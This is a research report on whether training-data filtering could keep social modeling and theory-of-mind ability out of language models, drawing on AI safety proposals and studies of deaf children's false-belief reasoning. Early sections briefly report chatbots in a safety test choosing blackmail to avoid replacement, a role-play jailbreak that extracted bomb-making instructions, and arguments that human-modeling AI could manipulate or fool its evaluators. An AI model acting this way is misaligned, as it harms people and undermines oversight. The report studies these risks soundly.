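# Can social modeling ability be kept out of a language model trained on ordinary text?

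## The proposal to withhold social knowledge from AI

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the text in a very large collection of human writing. Much of that writing is about what people want, what they believe, and how they persuade one another. A model learns whatever helps it predict, so some people have proposed leaving out part of this material, hoping that a model that learns less about people will be worse at manipulating them. Manipulation here means influencing people by exploiting their weaknesses or false beliefs rather than by giving them reasons and accurate information. The proposal has a recent legal version and an older technical one.

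### Skladany's "datarails"

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema, November 20, 2025), Penn State law professor Martin Skladany makes a legal version of the proposal. He asks lawmakers to ban research in behavioral economics and neuroscience from AI training data. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit what a chatbot may output. The banned behavioral economics research would include work on framing effects (the same choice looks different when described differently), loss aversion, anchoring, herd behavior and present bias. The banned neuroscience would range from how brain regions interact to how rewards, punishments and time pressure affect decisions.

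Skladany opens with a safety test by the AI company Anthropic. Chatbots with access to an executive's email found messages saying they would soon be replaced, along with a hint that the executive was having an affair, and they often chose blackmail. This is a poor example to support the ban he wants, because the chatbots needed to infer that the executive would want the affair kept secret, and they could have learned that from ordinary novels.

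Skladany's case against relying on guardrails is stronger. Users keep finding ways around them. One hacker told ChatGPT that he wanted to play a game, set up a fictional scenario, and eventually got bomb-making instructions. Other harmful output is hard to flag, such as a falsehood that a chatbot occasionally repeats among mostly accurate answers. He argues that developers cannot foresee every trick, but they can review a training set before they use it.

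To enforce the ban, he would require developers to verify that their data excludes the forbidden research, document how they checked, and disclose a random sample for inspection. Governments could try to trick finished models into revealing banned content, and could pay bounties to outside hackers who succeed. For compliance abroad, he relies on a treaty and on foreign developers' wish to keep selling in the United States. He would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialized educational tools that a firewall cuts off from the internet and from other AI programs. All these checks test for forbidden documents or traces of them, so a model that had worked out how to frighten a customer into buying without reading any behavioral economics would probably pass.

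Skladany partly concedes this, writing that even without the neuroscience, an AI "might be able to look at the ways we communicate with each other" and arrive at the same insights. He treats that as a future possibility that doesn't justify inaction now. But if language models already learn about people mainly from our communication, the ban would achieve much less than he hopes.

Skladany offers China's Great Firewall, which keeps discussion of Tiananmen Square away from Chinese internet users, as proof that scrubbing works. Chinese companies' filtering of training data is a closer parallel. They remove "problematic" information and compile datasets of forbidden keywords, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies can misuse AI safety methods. The Chinese regulator reportedly also requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must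 refuse to answer, which suggests that it does not rely on filtering alone. Ball and Hackemann add that keyword filters are better at removing specific facts and events than abstract concepts. By that reasoning, discussion of Tiananmen is easier to filter out than passages about making someone feel guilty, which aren't tied to a particular place or date. Skladany sees the Chinese case as an example to follow, but Ball and Hackemann see it as a warning, because whoever decides what to filter can use the same tool for their own ends.

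### Earlier proposals to avoid modeling humans

Six years earlier, researchers worried about far more capable systems had raised a broader version of the idea. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged their field to work on AI designs that do without "human models", which are learned models of what people prefer or approve of, or how they think and behave. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI.

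Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that people can judge an AI's work more reliably if the AI has no model of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the plan before building it. If the AI has no model of people, a plan that looks good to the inspectors is fair evidence of a good plan. If it has one, the plan may look good because it suits the inspectors, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

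Their second argument concerns manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can work out what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write, so builders who get a design slightly wrong could end up with a manipulator. They thought the worst outcomes were more likely in a system with detailed information about people, because those outcomes depend on such information.

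Those who proposed withholding social knowledge acknowledged several difficulties. It is hard to say what a system with no grasp of people would be good for, or how anyone would tell it what to do. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Their example of a system less likely to form human models was one that learns in a virtual world instead of from human text and video, and they did not suggest cleaning up human writing.

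The next year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a more concrete scheme called "STEM AI". It would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine the model's internals to check that it models nothing else. Hubinger thought such a model might be far less able to deceive people, but he also raised serious objections. A model confined to technical problems has limited uses, although some, such as protein folding, could still be very valuable. It might build a second model that reasons about the world outside the sandbox, even if it never does so itself. It also could not help with alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, because that requires thinking about people. The world might then get powerful technology sooner without being any better prepared for it.

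Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised another objection in a conversation with Garrabrant that Bensinger (2021) edited for publication as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. When people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, their feedback teaches it about people. A strict ban on human models would therefore rule out a kind of oversight that Shah thought could make AI much safer. Shah agreed that modeling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, and he favored using AI for physics and engineering ahead of sales and marketing. But he treated human modeling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task. He also expected that it would usually be much easier for a system to learn reasoning from humans than from scratch, and today's chatbots did learn from humans.

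### How a language model learns, and what a filter does

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model comes to represent things like grammar and jealousy, without being explicitly taught them, to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

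Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented each stage of training for a family of models with public training data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage, used another 100 billion, which the developers chose to improve code, mathematics and general question answering. Post-training then shaped how the model behaves. The model imitated sample answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practiced on tasks where the score for each attempt guided changes to its parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining total.

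Proposals to withhold knowledge focus on pretraining, the enormous first stage of training. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain this focus in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*: pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, post-training mostly brings them out in usable form, and an ability the model already has is extremely hard to remove.

Data filtering removes chosen text before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology text that might be relevant to biological weapons, a subject where filtering has worked well. The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than nine in ten documents. In the two-stage version, the rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples to score documents for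 unwanted content. The filter then removed documents that scored above a set threshold.

A filter's precision is the share of the text it removes that is unwanted, and its recall is the share of all unwanted text that it removes. Raising one usually lowers the other, and even a little missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, but a few of these quoted a line of French, and the model learned basic French. Discarding those documents whole would also have removed a lot of good English, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens.

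### A story about a book

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behavior. The usual test is the false-belief task, which dates back to 1983 work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories like the following.

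John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, someone moves the book to a basket. John comes back and looks for the book in the...

The answer is "box". To answer correctly, a reader has to notice that John missed the move and distinguish where he last saw the book from where it is now. In the control version, John watches the move, so the answer is "basket". A reader who tracks only the book's location gets the control right and the other story wrong. To test a language model, the researchers stop the text just before the last word and compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket".

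Other versions mislead the character with a label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, the character has no false belief, although the wording of the story barely changes.

Trott and colleagues note evidence that exposure to language strengthens this ability in humans, though not all of that evidence establishes cause. The story is ordinary, which matters for filtering. It contains no psychology or advice, and the ending above doesn't even have a verb like "think".

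John's personality doesn't affect the answer, because anyone who had left the room would look in the box. Persuading a particular person also requires inferring that person's traits, knowledge and likely reactions from their writing. In the rest of this report, "social modeling ability" means both theory of mind and this second ability.

### Three targets for a filter

"Social knowledge" therefore covers three different things that someone might want to keep out of a model. Skladany's list addresses only the first, written knowledge about influencing people. A typical text might state the lesson outright: "People work harder to avoid a loss than to win a gain of the same size, so describe the offer as something the customer is about to lose." Much of this writing appears in journals, textbooks and sales manuals, and uses terms that a keyword list can catch. O'Brien and colleagues suspect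 that filtering works well on precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but badly on general tendencies such as toxicity. Research on loss aversion seems suited to filtering. The filter would still leave gaps, because people used the trick long before economists named it, and a shopkeeper's memoir can teach it without technical terms, much as the English documents passed on French.

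The second target is the ability to reason about what others believe. A typical text could be two sentences from a novel: "Anna had burned the letter before he came home. He spent the whole evening going through the desk." A model can predict the second sentence more easily if it keeps track of what the man does not know. The passage contains no keyword that a filter could search for. A classifier trained to recognize such passages would find them in novels, histories, court reports and family emails, so a filter that caught most of them would remove a large part of ordinary writing.

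Removing all of that might still not be enough. Besides direct evidence, which is text that contains the thing to be learned, a model might also learn from indirect evidence, which is text that helps it learn the thing without containing it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the internal components a language model used to solve false-belief stories. They found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, including one between a photograph and a scene that has since changed. If models solve the book story partly in this way, then text about old photographs or outdated records could help train the same components. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has components specific to beliefs.

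The third target is the ability to infer what a particular writer or reader is like. For example, a post on a housing forum might read: "Sorry if this is a stupid question, but my landlord says I have to pay for the new boiler. Is that right? I only moved here for university in September." Although the post doesn't teach persuasion or describe a character, a reader can tell that the writer is probably young, rents, knows little about tenancy law and may defer to someone who sounds official. A model that infers these traits will better predict the student's next message and the tone of the replies. The same is true of almost any text with an author. A filter could remove explicit self-descriptions such as "I'm a nervous person", but the wording of the question would still reveal what the student is like, and the filter would have to delete the whole post to remove those clues.

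## What happens to children who miss early conversation

The closest human parallel to removing text from a model's training is a child who gets little language in the first years of life, as many deaf children do. Since the 1990s, psychologists have given these children false-belief tasks to learn whether people need conversation to understand what others believe. The results therefore bear mainly on reasoning about beliefs, and much less on written knowledge about influencing people or on inferring what a particular person is like.

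Gagne and Coppola (2017) report in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* that only 5 to 10 percent of deaf children have deaf parents who sign. These children get fluent conversation from birth and reach the usual language milestones on time. The rest have hearing parents who do not know sign language, and few of those parents ever become fluent. Even parents who start learning at once have to talk to their child in a language they barely know. The philosopher Begby (2023) points out in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* that these children get far less conversation than hearing children do, and that it tends to be less fluent and less spontaneous. They can see people argue over a toy or hunt for their keys, but they miss most of what those people say about it.

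### Late signers and native signers

In 1995 Peterson and Siegal used an interpreter, who mixed signs and speech, to test 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13 on two versions of a doll task much like the story about John's book. Only 35 percent passed both versions, although their nonverbal intelligence was in the normal range. For comparison, Begby cites a 1985 study in which 85 percent of typically developing children, with an average age of about four and a half, passed a similar task. Of the deaf children, 24 had hearing parents. The other two had deaf, signing parents and did well.

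In 1999, Peterson and Siegal gave three false-belief tasks to 59 deaf children. Meristo and Surian (2025) report the averages in their review of this research, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. The 34 "late signers", deaf children from hearing families, passed an average of 1.44 tasks at an average age of nine. The 11 "native signers", who had grown up with another deaf signer at home, passed 2.73. Deaf children with milder hearing loss, who used spoken language, passed 2.21. Hearing preschoolers half the late signers' age passed 2.52. The deaf groups did not differ reliably in age, nonverbal intelligence or language ability. However, teachers rated language ability on a five-point scale, which could easily miss a real difference.

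Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested a much larger group of 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Some used American Sign Language and others used spoken English. Children with hearing parents lagged behind in both language groups, so the problem was not specific to signing.

A false-belief task is partly a language test, because the child has to follow a story and understand a question. A child could take "Where will she look?", for example, to mean where she ought to look. Schick and colleagues therefore included tasks that needed little language, and Begby quotes their finding that the children were often failing "the tasks of all varieties". In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal reduced the language by using pictures of thoughts, in studies of 100 and 39 children. Late signers still did worse, even after the researchers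 accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive function (skills such as holding back a first response). *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of clauses like "she thinks that..." predict their success even when the task hardly uses language. This suggests that they need language to develop the reasoning, not only to understand the question. The evidence is still correlational, and a child with a large vocabulary has probably had more conversation of every kind.

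Early signing at home may not be enough either. Meristo and colleagues tested 61 deaf children and teenagers in Estonia and Sweden on eight theory-of-mind tasks. Native signers at schools that taught in both sign and speech scored 82 percent, the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught through speech and lipreading scored only 56 percent, about the same as late signers. This second group of native signers had only 13 members, and their schools may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that children need good conversation to continue for years after an early start.

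### The Nicaraguan signers

Until the late 1970s Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children, and most of them grew up with no language at all. Then the authorities began busing deaf children to a school in Managua, which tried and failed to teach them lipreading and finger-spelled Spanish. In the playground the children made up their own signs, and each new group of pupils added more. Linguists now recognize these signs as a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Its early form had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and people who learned that form as children often struggled to pick up later additions. They grew up fluent in a language with few words for beliefs, so they resemble a model trained on filtered text more closely than other deaf groups do.

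Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult signers for two years, recording which mental-state signs they used and giving them a false-belief task in pictures. According to Scientific American, the pictures told a story about a boy whose toy was moved while he was away, and signers chose an ending in which he looked for it in either the old place or the new one. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few mental-state signs and failed the task. But signers whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs.

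Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives a mature theory of mind, and that 25 years of social life could not replace language. Their study is the best evidence that people can acquire this ability late, but it is less clear what they acquired it from. Signers learn new signs by spending time with people who use them, so the conversations may have mattered as much as the words.

Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, were less optimistic about late learning. They tested 22 signers in another town using cartoons. In one, a boy thinks he has hooked a fish but has caught an old boot, and the participant had to point to what the boy was thinking of. Ten of the 11 people who had started learning to sign by age 10 passed, but only four of the 11 who had started later did. The late starters were 24 years old on average and had been signing for about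 six years, compared with seven for the early starters, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, Morgan and Kegl had no standard test of fluency, and the early starters may simply have been better signers. Four late starters passed, so age 10 cannot be an absolute cutoff.

Gagne and Coppola studied a more extreme case, four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never acquired a conventional language. Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with their families through gestures they invented. To avoid telling a story, the researchers let each participant experience a false belief first. The participant chose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies, and found that the four cookies were ceramic fakes. A newcomer then came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. All four homesigners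 predicted the plate of two real cookies instead of the four fakes. They also failed a similar game with a matchbox that had a key inside. Yet they did as well as the comparison groups when they had to say what another person could see, how an object looked from the other side of a table, or what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

The comparison groups make these failures harder to interpret. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers who had heard language since birth but had almost no schooling, four failed the cookie game and five failed the matchbox game. So the games seem to require something besides language, perhaps familiarity with school-like exercises. Six signers from the first group of pupils in Managua, by then aged 35 to 45, did no better than the Spanish speakers: three passed the cookie game and one passed the matchbox game. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False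 belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, later reported the same contrast in homesigners between visual perspective-taking and false beliefs.

Begby doubts that any of these failures reveal a serious social deficit. Homesigners make sure they have someone's attention before they gesture, watch whether the person has understood, and repeat or change the gesture if not. They could hardly do this without some sense of what the other person knows. This skill also comes close to predicting a particular person's reactions, and they learned it without a shared language. Other studies partly support Begby. Meristo and Surian describe deaf children who failed standard false-belief tasks but could explain well, in terms of beliefs, why a mistaken character had acted that way. Morgan and Kegl's late learners mentioned characters' mental states when they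 retold a cartoon, although they often left out deception and ignorance. So these people lack only part of theory of mind. But everyday social skill does not explain why native signers so often do better than late signers on the same tasks.

### How long the delay lasts

Many deaf children catch up at least partly. Russell and colleagues (1998), in *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, tested deaf children aged 4 to 16 and found that significantly more 13- to 16-year-olds passed than younger children. By Begby's account, though, even these teenagers only approached the success rate of hearing four-year-olds. Meristo and Surian also describe a study that followed 270 children with hearing loss from age seven and a half to nine and a half, using a harder task about what one character thinks another character believes. The share who passed rose from 38 to 63 percent, while among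 hearing children it rose from 57 to 81 percent. Both groups improved at about the same rate, so the gap remained. Some of it may come from reading ability, because the test was in writing.

Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, should shorten the period of deprivation, but studies of their effects conflict. In one study that Meristo and Surian review, 25 children received implants at about age one. At four or five, 60 percent of them passed a moved-object task, compared with 68 percent of hearing children, which is not a reliable difference. In a Swedish study, children who had received implants at about 18 months scored 42 percent at age six or seven, while hearing children scored 96 percent. Pluta, Krysztofiak and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs*, studied 39 Polish children who received their first implants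 between 5 and 20 months. Parents rated how well their children understood others in daily life, and the children with implants still scored lower than hearing children. An earlier study by the same group had found a delay of about a year and a half on false-belief tasks.

One study goes against the whole account. Among 94 deaf college students, the age at which they learned to sign did not predict how well they understood sarcasm, bluffing or beliefs about beliefs, and the nine native signers did no better than the rest. Meristo and Surian criticize this study because it included students who misunderstood the basic facts of the stories and probably relied on written English. The group of native signers was also very small.

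Meristo and Surian raise another possible explanation for the delay, that whatever made a child deaf may also have affected the child's brain. Nobody has tested this. Some blind children also do badly on theory-of-mind tasks, but one study found the delay only in those whose blindness came from neural damage, not in those with a defect of the eyeball. Native signers' good scores show that deafness alone does not cause the delay, but late signers may have become deaf for different reasons.

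### Brain responses to stories about minds

Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, used brain scans to address the concern that language only helps children take the test. They looked mainly at the right temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain that in adults responds strongly to stories about beliefs and desires. In young children it also responds to other social information, and it becomes more selective as they grow up.

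Children in the scanner watched a woman tell stories in American Sign Language. Some stories were about what characters thought or wanted, some about their looks and relationships, and some about physical events. The children did not have to predict anyone's behavior. For each child, the researchers calculated

selectivity = 100 × (mental − social) / (mental − physical),

where each word stands for the region's average response to that type of story. A child whose brain responded to social stories as weakly as to physical ones would score 100, and a child whose brain responded to them as strongly as to mental ones would score 0. Fifteen native signers averaged 55.4. Eight children whose first contact with sign language had come late, by anything from three months to seven years, averaged 25.5, which is closer to the pattern in younger children.

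The late signers responded strongly to the stories about minds, whereas a failure to understand those stories should have produced a weak response. The difference came from their higher response to the social stories. All the children were fluent signers, and the brain's language regions showed no effect of late exposure. Richardson and colleagues conclude that early language directly shapes the development of the brain region that responds to stories about minds.

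Their behavioral results are more mixed. Children with longer delays did worse on a signed theory-of-mind task, even after the researchers controlled for signing ability, but not on a task that used pictures. On the false-belief questions, the groups did not differ reliably in either format. Richardson and colleagues reject the test-taking explanation, which this pattern seems to support, because both groups did better on false beliefs with a signed story than with only pictures, so language was helping them rather than hiding what they could do. They suspect that these fairly old, fluent children lagged only on advanced concepts such as lies and sarcasm, which the picture task left out.

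The scans make it less likely that language only helps children pass the test, but eight children are too few to settle the matter. Selectivity did not correlate with the children's theory-of-mind scores, so it is unclear what low selectivity means for a child's understanding of other people. Adults who had learned to sign late showed no reduction in selectivity, which suggests that the effect fades, though the adults and children were different people.

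### The dispute over infants

If babies already understand false beliefs, they cannot have learned the idea from conversation. Roby and Scott (2016) write in *Think Fast! Mental-state Language is Related to the Speed of False-belief Reasoning* that infants appear to show this understanding in their first year when researchers test them appropriately. Researchers usually measure where a child looks instead of asking a question. In one version for toddlers, a cartoon cat sees a mouse hide in one of two boxes, each by an exit from a forked tunnel. The cat goes away and the mouse switches boxes. When the cat comes back and enters the tunnel, a child who understands what the cat believes should look toward the exit by the first box.

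Meristo and colleagues showed this cartoon to ten toddlers with hearing loss and ten hearing toddlers, all about two years old. When the cat's belief was false, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the correct exit, and none of those with hearing loss did. When the cat's belief was true, eight in each group looked the right way. The toddlers had no question to misunderstand, so this result seems to address the worry about test-taking even more directly than the brain scans do.

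The method itself is in doubt. Other researchers have not consistently replicated many of the best-known infant results, as Meristo and Surian acknowledge, and all the eye-tracking studies of children with hearing loss come from Meristo's own group. In one of those studies, eight children with implants scored above chance on spoken questions about false beliefs but only at chance on the cartoon, which was supposed to be easier. Skeptics suggest that infants who pass such tests may be using learned behavior patterns or simple shifts of attention. Meristo and Surian point to newer experiments that are hard to explain that way, so the dispute remains open.

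Even if the infant results hold up, conversation could still matter by giving children practice using an ability they already have. The link Roby and Scott draw between mental-state language and how quickly adults reason about false beliefs fits this view. An eye-tracking test of the Nicaraguan adults who failed the picture task might have helped decide the question, but The Transmitter noted that nobody had done one.

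### Why a model is a different kind of learner

A deaf child in a hearing family has people around but not much language. Studies of deaf children and adults therefore test whether someone can learn about false beliefs from social life with little or no language. It seems that many people can't, or do so only late. The studies don't show whether a learner could manage with language alone, which is what someone filtering training data needs to know, because a language model has plenty of language but no social life.

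Late signers also miss much more than the talk about beliefs that a filter would remove. They miss talk about tools, food and what happened yesterday, as well as early practice in following a story, and any of this could contribute to the delay. The early Nicaraguan signers are a closer match to a filtered model, because they had a working language with few words for mental states. Their failures are the best human evidence that a gap of this kind matters. But their language was new and still developing in other ways too, and they had nothing like the large body of text that a filtered model would still read.

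The homesigners could handle outdated photographs but not false beliefs, whereas the language model that Sahin and colleagues studied used some of the same components for both. If the homesigners are typical of people, learning to track outdated pictures does not automatically teach someone to track outdated beliefs, and text about photographs might undermine a filter less than feared. This is only a hint, because there were only four homesigners, all adults, and people learn very differently from language models.

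Evidence that people can improve later makes filtering look less promising. Some Nicaraguan signers improved within two years as their language grew, and short training programs have raised deaf children's scores within weeks. If models can also catch up, filtering the pretraining data would only delay the ability, unless developers also kept the filtered material out of post-training.

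## Which parts of language help children understand minds

Late signers miss many kinds of talk at once, so studies of hearing children are a better guide to which kind a filter would have to remove. Most children begin to pass false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five, when their language is also growing fast, and psychologists have tried to find out which part of that language helps them do it. The four main candidates are words for mental states, a certain kind of clause, conversations in which people see things differently, and stories. Each would need a different filter. Like the work on deaf children, nearly all of this research measures only reasoning about beliefs.

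### Four accounts and the filters they would need

Vocabulary is the simplest candidate. Nobody can see a thought, so a child who hears "think" or "forget" has to work out what the word refers to, and may form the concept in the process. If vocabulary is what helps, a filter would have to remove text that mentions what people think, know, want or feel. A keyword list could find much of this text, but it would have to cover hundreds of English verbs, and it would also catch sentences like "I think the shop is shut", where "think" mainly signals uncertainty.

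Jill de Villiers and Peter de Villiers, psychologists at Smith College, put more weight on grammar. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, they argue for the role of sentential complements, which are clauses embedded under a verb, as in "Miriam said that she baked the bread". That sentence can be true even if Miriam never baked anything, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can be true only if she did bake it. On their account, complements give children a way to hold a false statement in mind and attribute it to someone. A picture alone can't do that, and calling Miriam's friend "deluded" doesn't specify what the friend believes, so it doesn't help predict what the friend will do.

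This only works with a non-factive verb, such as "think" or "say", which, unlike "know", does not imply that what follows is true. De Villiers and de Villiers suspect that children learn the pattern mostly from "say", because they can check "You said you fed the dog" against an empty bowl, and later extend it to thoughts. If so, a filter would have to remove reported speech as well as reported thought. Software that analyzes grammar could find most of these clauses, but they appear throughout nearly every news story and court report.

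The psychologist Paul Harris emphasizes conversation instead. As Kaltefleiter explains, Harris thinks children learn from exchanging information with their parents, because they repeatedly encounter cases where two people believe different things or where a belief conflicts with the facts. Suppose a child picks up a sponge that looks like a rock. The child says, "It's a rock," and a parent answers, "No, squeeze it." Neither has used a mental verb or a complement. To remove this kind of evidence, a filter would need to recognize corrections, disagreements and misunderstandings wherever they occur, including in most forum threads and a lot of dialogue.

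Stories could teach children about minds through their plots. Little Red Riding Hood walks up to the bed because she thinks the wolf is her grandmother, and a listener who misses this can't make sense of what she does. If this is how language teaches children about minds, a filter would have to remove fiction, and probably biography, anecdotes and much of history too.

### Which language skills go with false-belief understanding

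In 2007 Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ann Dack pooled 104 studies that measured both language and false-belief understanding in young children. Every kind of language skill was associated with better false-belief scores. Receptive vocabulary accounted for 12 percent of the variation in those scores, knowledge of word meanings more broadly for 23 percent, general language ability for 27 percent and grammar for 29 percent. Memory for complements accounted for the most, 44 percent, although fewer studies had measured it.

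The complement test behind that last figure resembles a false-belief task, so the figure may support the complement account less strongly than it appears to. The child hears, for example, that a woman said there was a bug in her cereal, sees that it was only a raisin, and has to answer what the woman said was in her cereal. In both tests the child must hold back the true answer and give the false one. De Villiers and de Villiers reply that the complement test takes no mind-reading, because the story has already supplied the answer. Three-year-olds still tend to say "raisin". The reply is fair, but a child who is bad at ignoring reality would do badly on both tests for that reason alone.

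Later comparisons found weaker support for the role of complements. Farrar and colleagues gathered 18 studies that measured both complements and general language, and in 10 of them general language was the better predictor. Six of those 10 involved children who spoke Cantonese or Korean, in which the verb itself can mark a belief as false. Cantonese has hardly any visible markers of complement clauses. In a large study that followed children in Hong Kong, many still did poorly on the complement test at age six, and mastering complements did not seem to be necessary for understanding false beliefs. *Theory of Mind Deficits and Social Emotional Functioning in Preschoolers* describes a study of English-speaking children with language impairments in which vocabulary and general grammar predicted false-belief scores, but the children's grasp of complements did not correlate with them.

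Studies that follow the same children over time can at least show which ability comes first. De Villiers and Jennie Pyers tested 28 preschoolers four times in a year and found that children could cope with false complements before they understood false beliefs, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The review *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* describes another study in which early language, especially grammar, predicted later theory of mind, but early theory of mind did not predict later language.

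De Villiers and de Villiers recently ran the largest study of this kind, testing 258 children from mostly low-income families in Texas and Florida at the start and end of a preschool year. Each child answered 14 false-belief questions, some of which used pictures with empty thought bubbles and very little speech. The researchers also measured vocabulary, grammar, complements and the ability to hold back a first response (inhibitory control). Of the language measures, children's grasp of complements was most closely tied to their false-belief scores at the end of the year (standardized coefficient 0.31), followed by vocabulary (0.20), while general grammar added nothing.

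De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that vocabulary and inhibitory control get children started, and that complements matter most after that. But a link between two skills at the end of the year can't show which one produced the other. Vocabulary at the start of the year predicted false-belief understanding at the end better (0.26) than complements did (0.14). Complements still made an independent contribution, but these results don't show that they matter most.

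### Training experiments

In a 2003 experiment, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained English-speaking children aged three and four on complements, on false-belief tasks themselves, or on relative clauses, which are about as complex as complements but do not report what anyone says or thinks. The first two groups got better at false-belief tasks and the relative-clause group did not, so the training on complements probably caused that group's improvement. The complement training used only verbs of communication such as "say", so the children did not need practice with words like "think" to improve.

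The content of the training is less clear. Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, reread the training scripts and found only two genuine complement clauses. Most of the rest was direct speech, such as "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" The children may have learned from hearing people say things that were plainly untrue, whatever the grammar. The result for relative clauses is also uncertain. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* cites two studies, one in Turkish, in which children who were better at relative clauses were also better at understanding false beliefs, though both studies were correlational.

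*The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (Lohmann and Tomasello, 2003) describes the most useful experiment for anyone designing a filter, because it varied conversation and grammar separately. German-speaking preschoolers had three training sessions. One group handled misleading objects, such as a sponge that looks like a rock, while the experimenter said little more than "Oh! Look!" A second group handled the same objects and talked about what each one seemed to be and what it was, without any mental-state words. A third group heard sentences with complements but saw no misleading objects. A fourth group handled the objects, talked about them, and heard sentences with complements.

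| Training | Misleading objects | Talk contrasting two views | Sentential complements | False-belief understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | Yes | No | No | No improvement |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | No | Improved |
| Complements | No | No | Yes | Improved |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Improved most |

Conversation and complements each helped without the other, so neither the de Villiers account nor Harris's can be the whole explanation. Seeing that things are not what they seem was not enough on its own. Lohmann, Tomasello and Meyer (2012) conclude in *Linguistic Communication and Social Understanding* that children need language to make progress with false beliefs. The experiment can't establish that, because the children who got no language had only three short sessions and might have improved with many more.

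Boeg Thomsen and colleagues found problems here too. Children in the conversation group apparently heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times, and "what he says" is technically a complement. It seems unlikely to explain their progress, because it does not state anything that could be false, which is the property that is supposed to matter. A more serious problem affects all five complement-training studies they reviewed. The tests afterwards included questions like "What did you think was in the box when you first saw it?" Children who had just practiced complements may simply have understood the question better.

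An adaptation of the German experiment, run with 104 Catalan-speaking children aged about three and a half, had different results. Children who practiced complements while looking at ordinary objects did not improve. The group that improved most heard almost nothing except two names for each misleading object, "a tomato" and then "a candle". They heard no complements or mental verbs, or even the verb "say". Afterwards they averaged 3.7 out of 5 on false-belief tasks, compared with 2.4 for children who had seen the objects without hearing the names. If the result is right, hearing two conflicting nouns at the right moment can help children as much as any special grammar, and a filter could not realistically find such pairs of nouns.

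Boeg Thomsen and colleagues then ran a better-controlled test of complements with 76 English three-year-olds. All the children did the same training activities, with misleading objects, books with peepholes, and a doll who looked for things in the wrong places. Only the wording differed. One group heard "That's a tiger", another "I think that that's a tiger", and the third "He thinks that that's a tiger". The false-belief tests contained no complements. The "I think" group improved more than the group that heard simple sentences. The "he thinks" group did not improve reliably more than the simple-sentence group, but the two complement groups didn't differ reliably from each other either.

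Boeg Thomsen and colleagues call this strong support for a causal effect, but the effect seems to be confined to children who started with a weak grasp of complements. They scored each question by whether a child's answer got better (1), stayed the same (0) or got worse (−1). The advantage of the "I think" training was 0.35 points per question, and it shrank by about 0.03 for every point a child had scored on an earlier complement test. The average score on that test was about 10 out of 32. If the 0.35 applies to a child who scored zero, as the model's form suggests, an average child gained very little from hearing "I think". Gains across all three groups were also small, from 2.0 correct answers out of five to 2.3.

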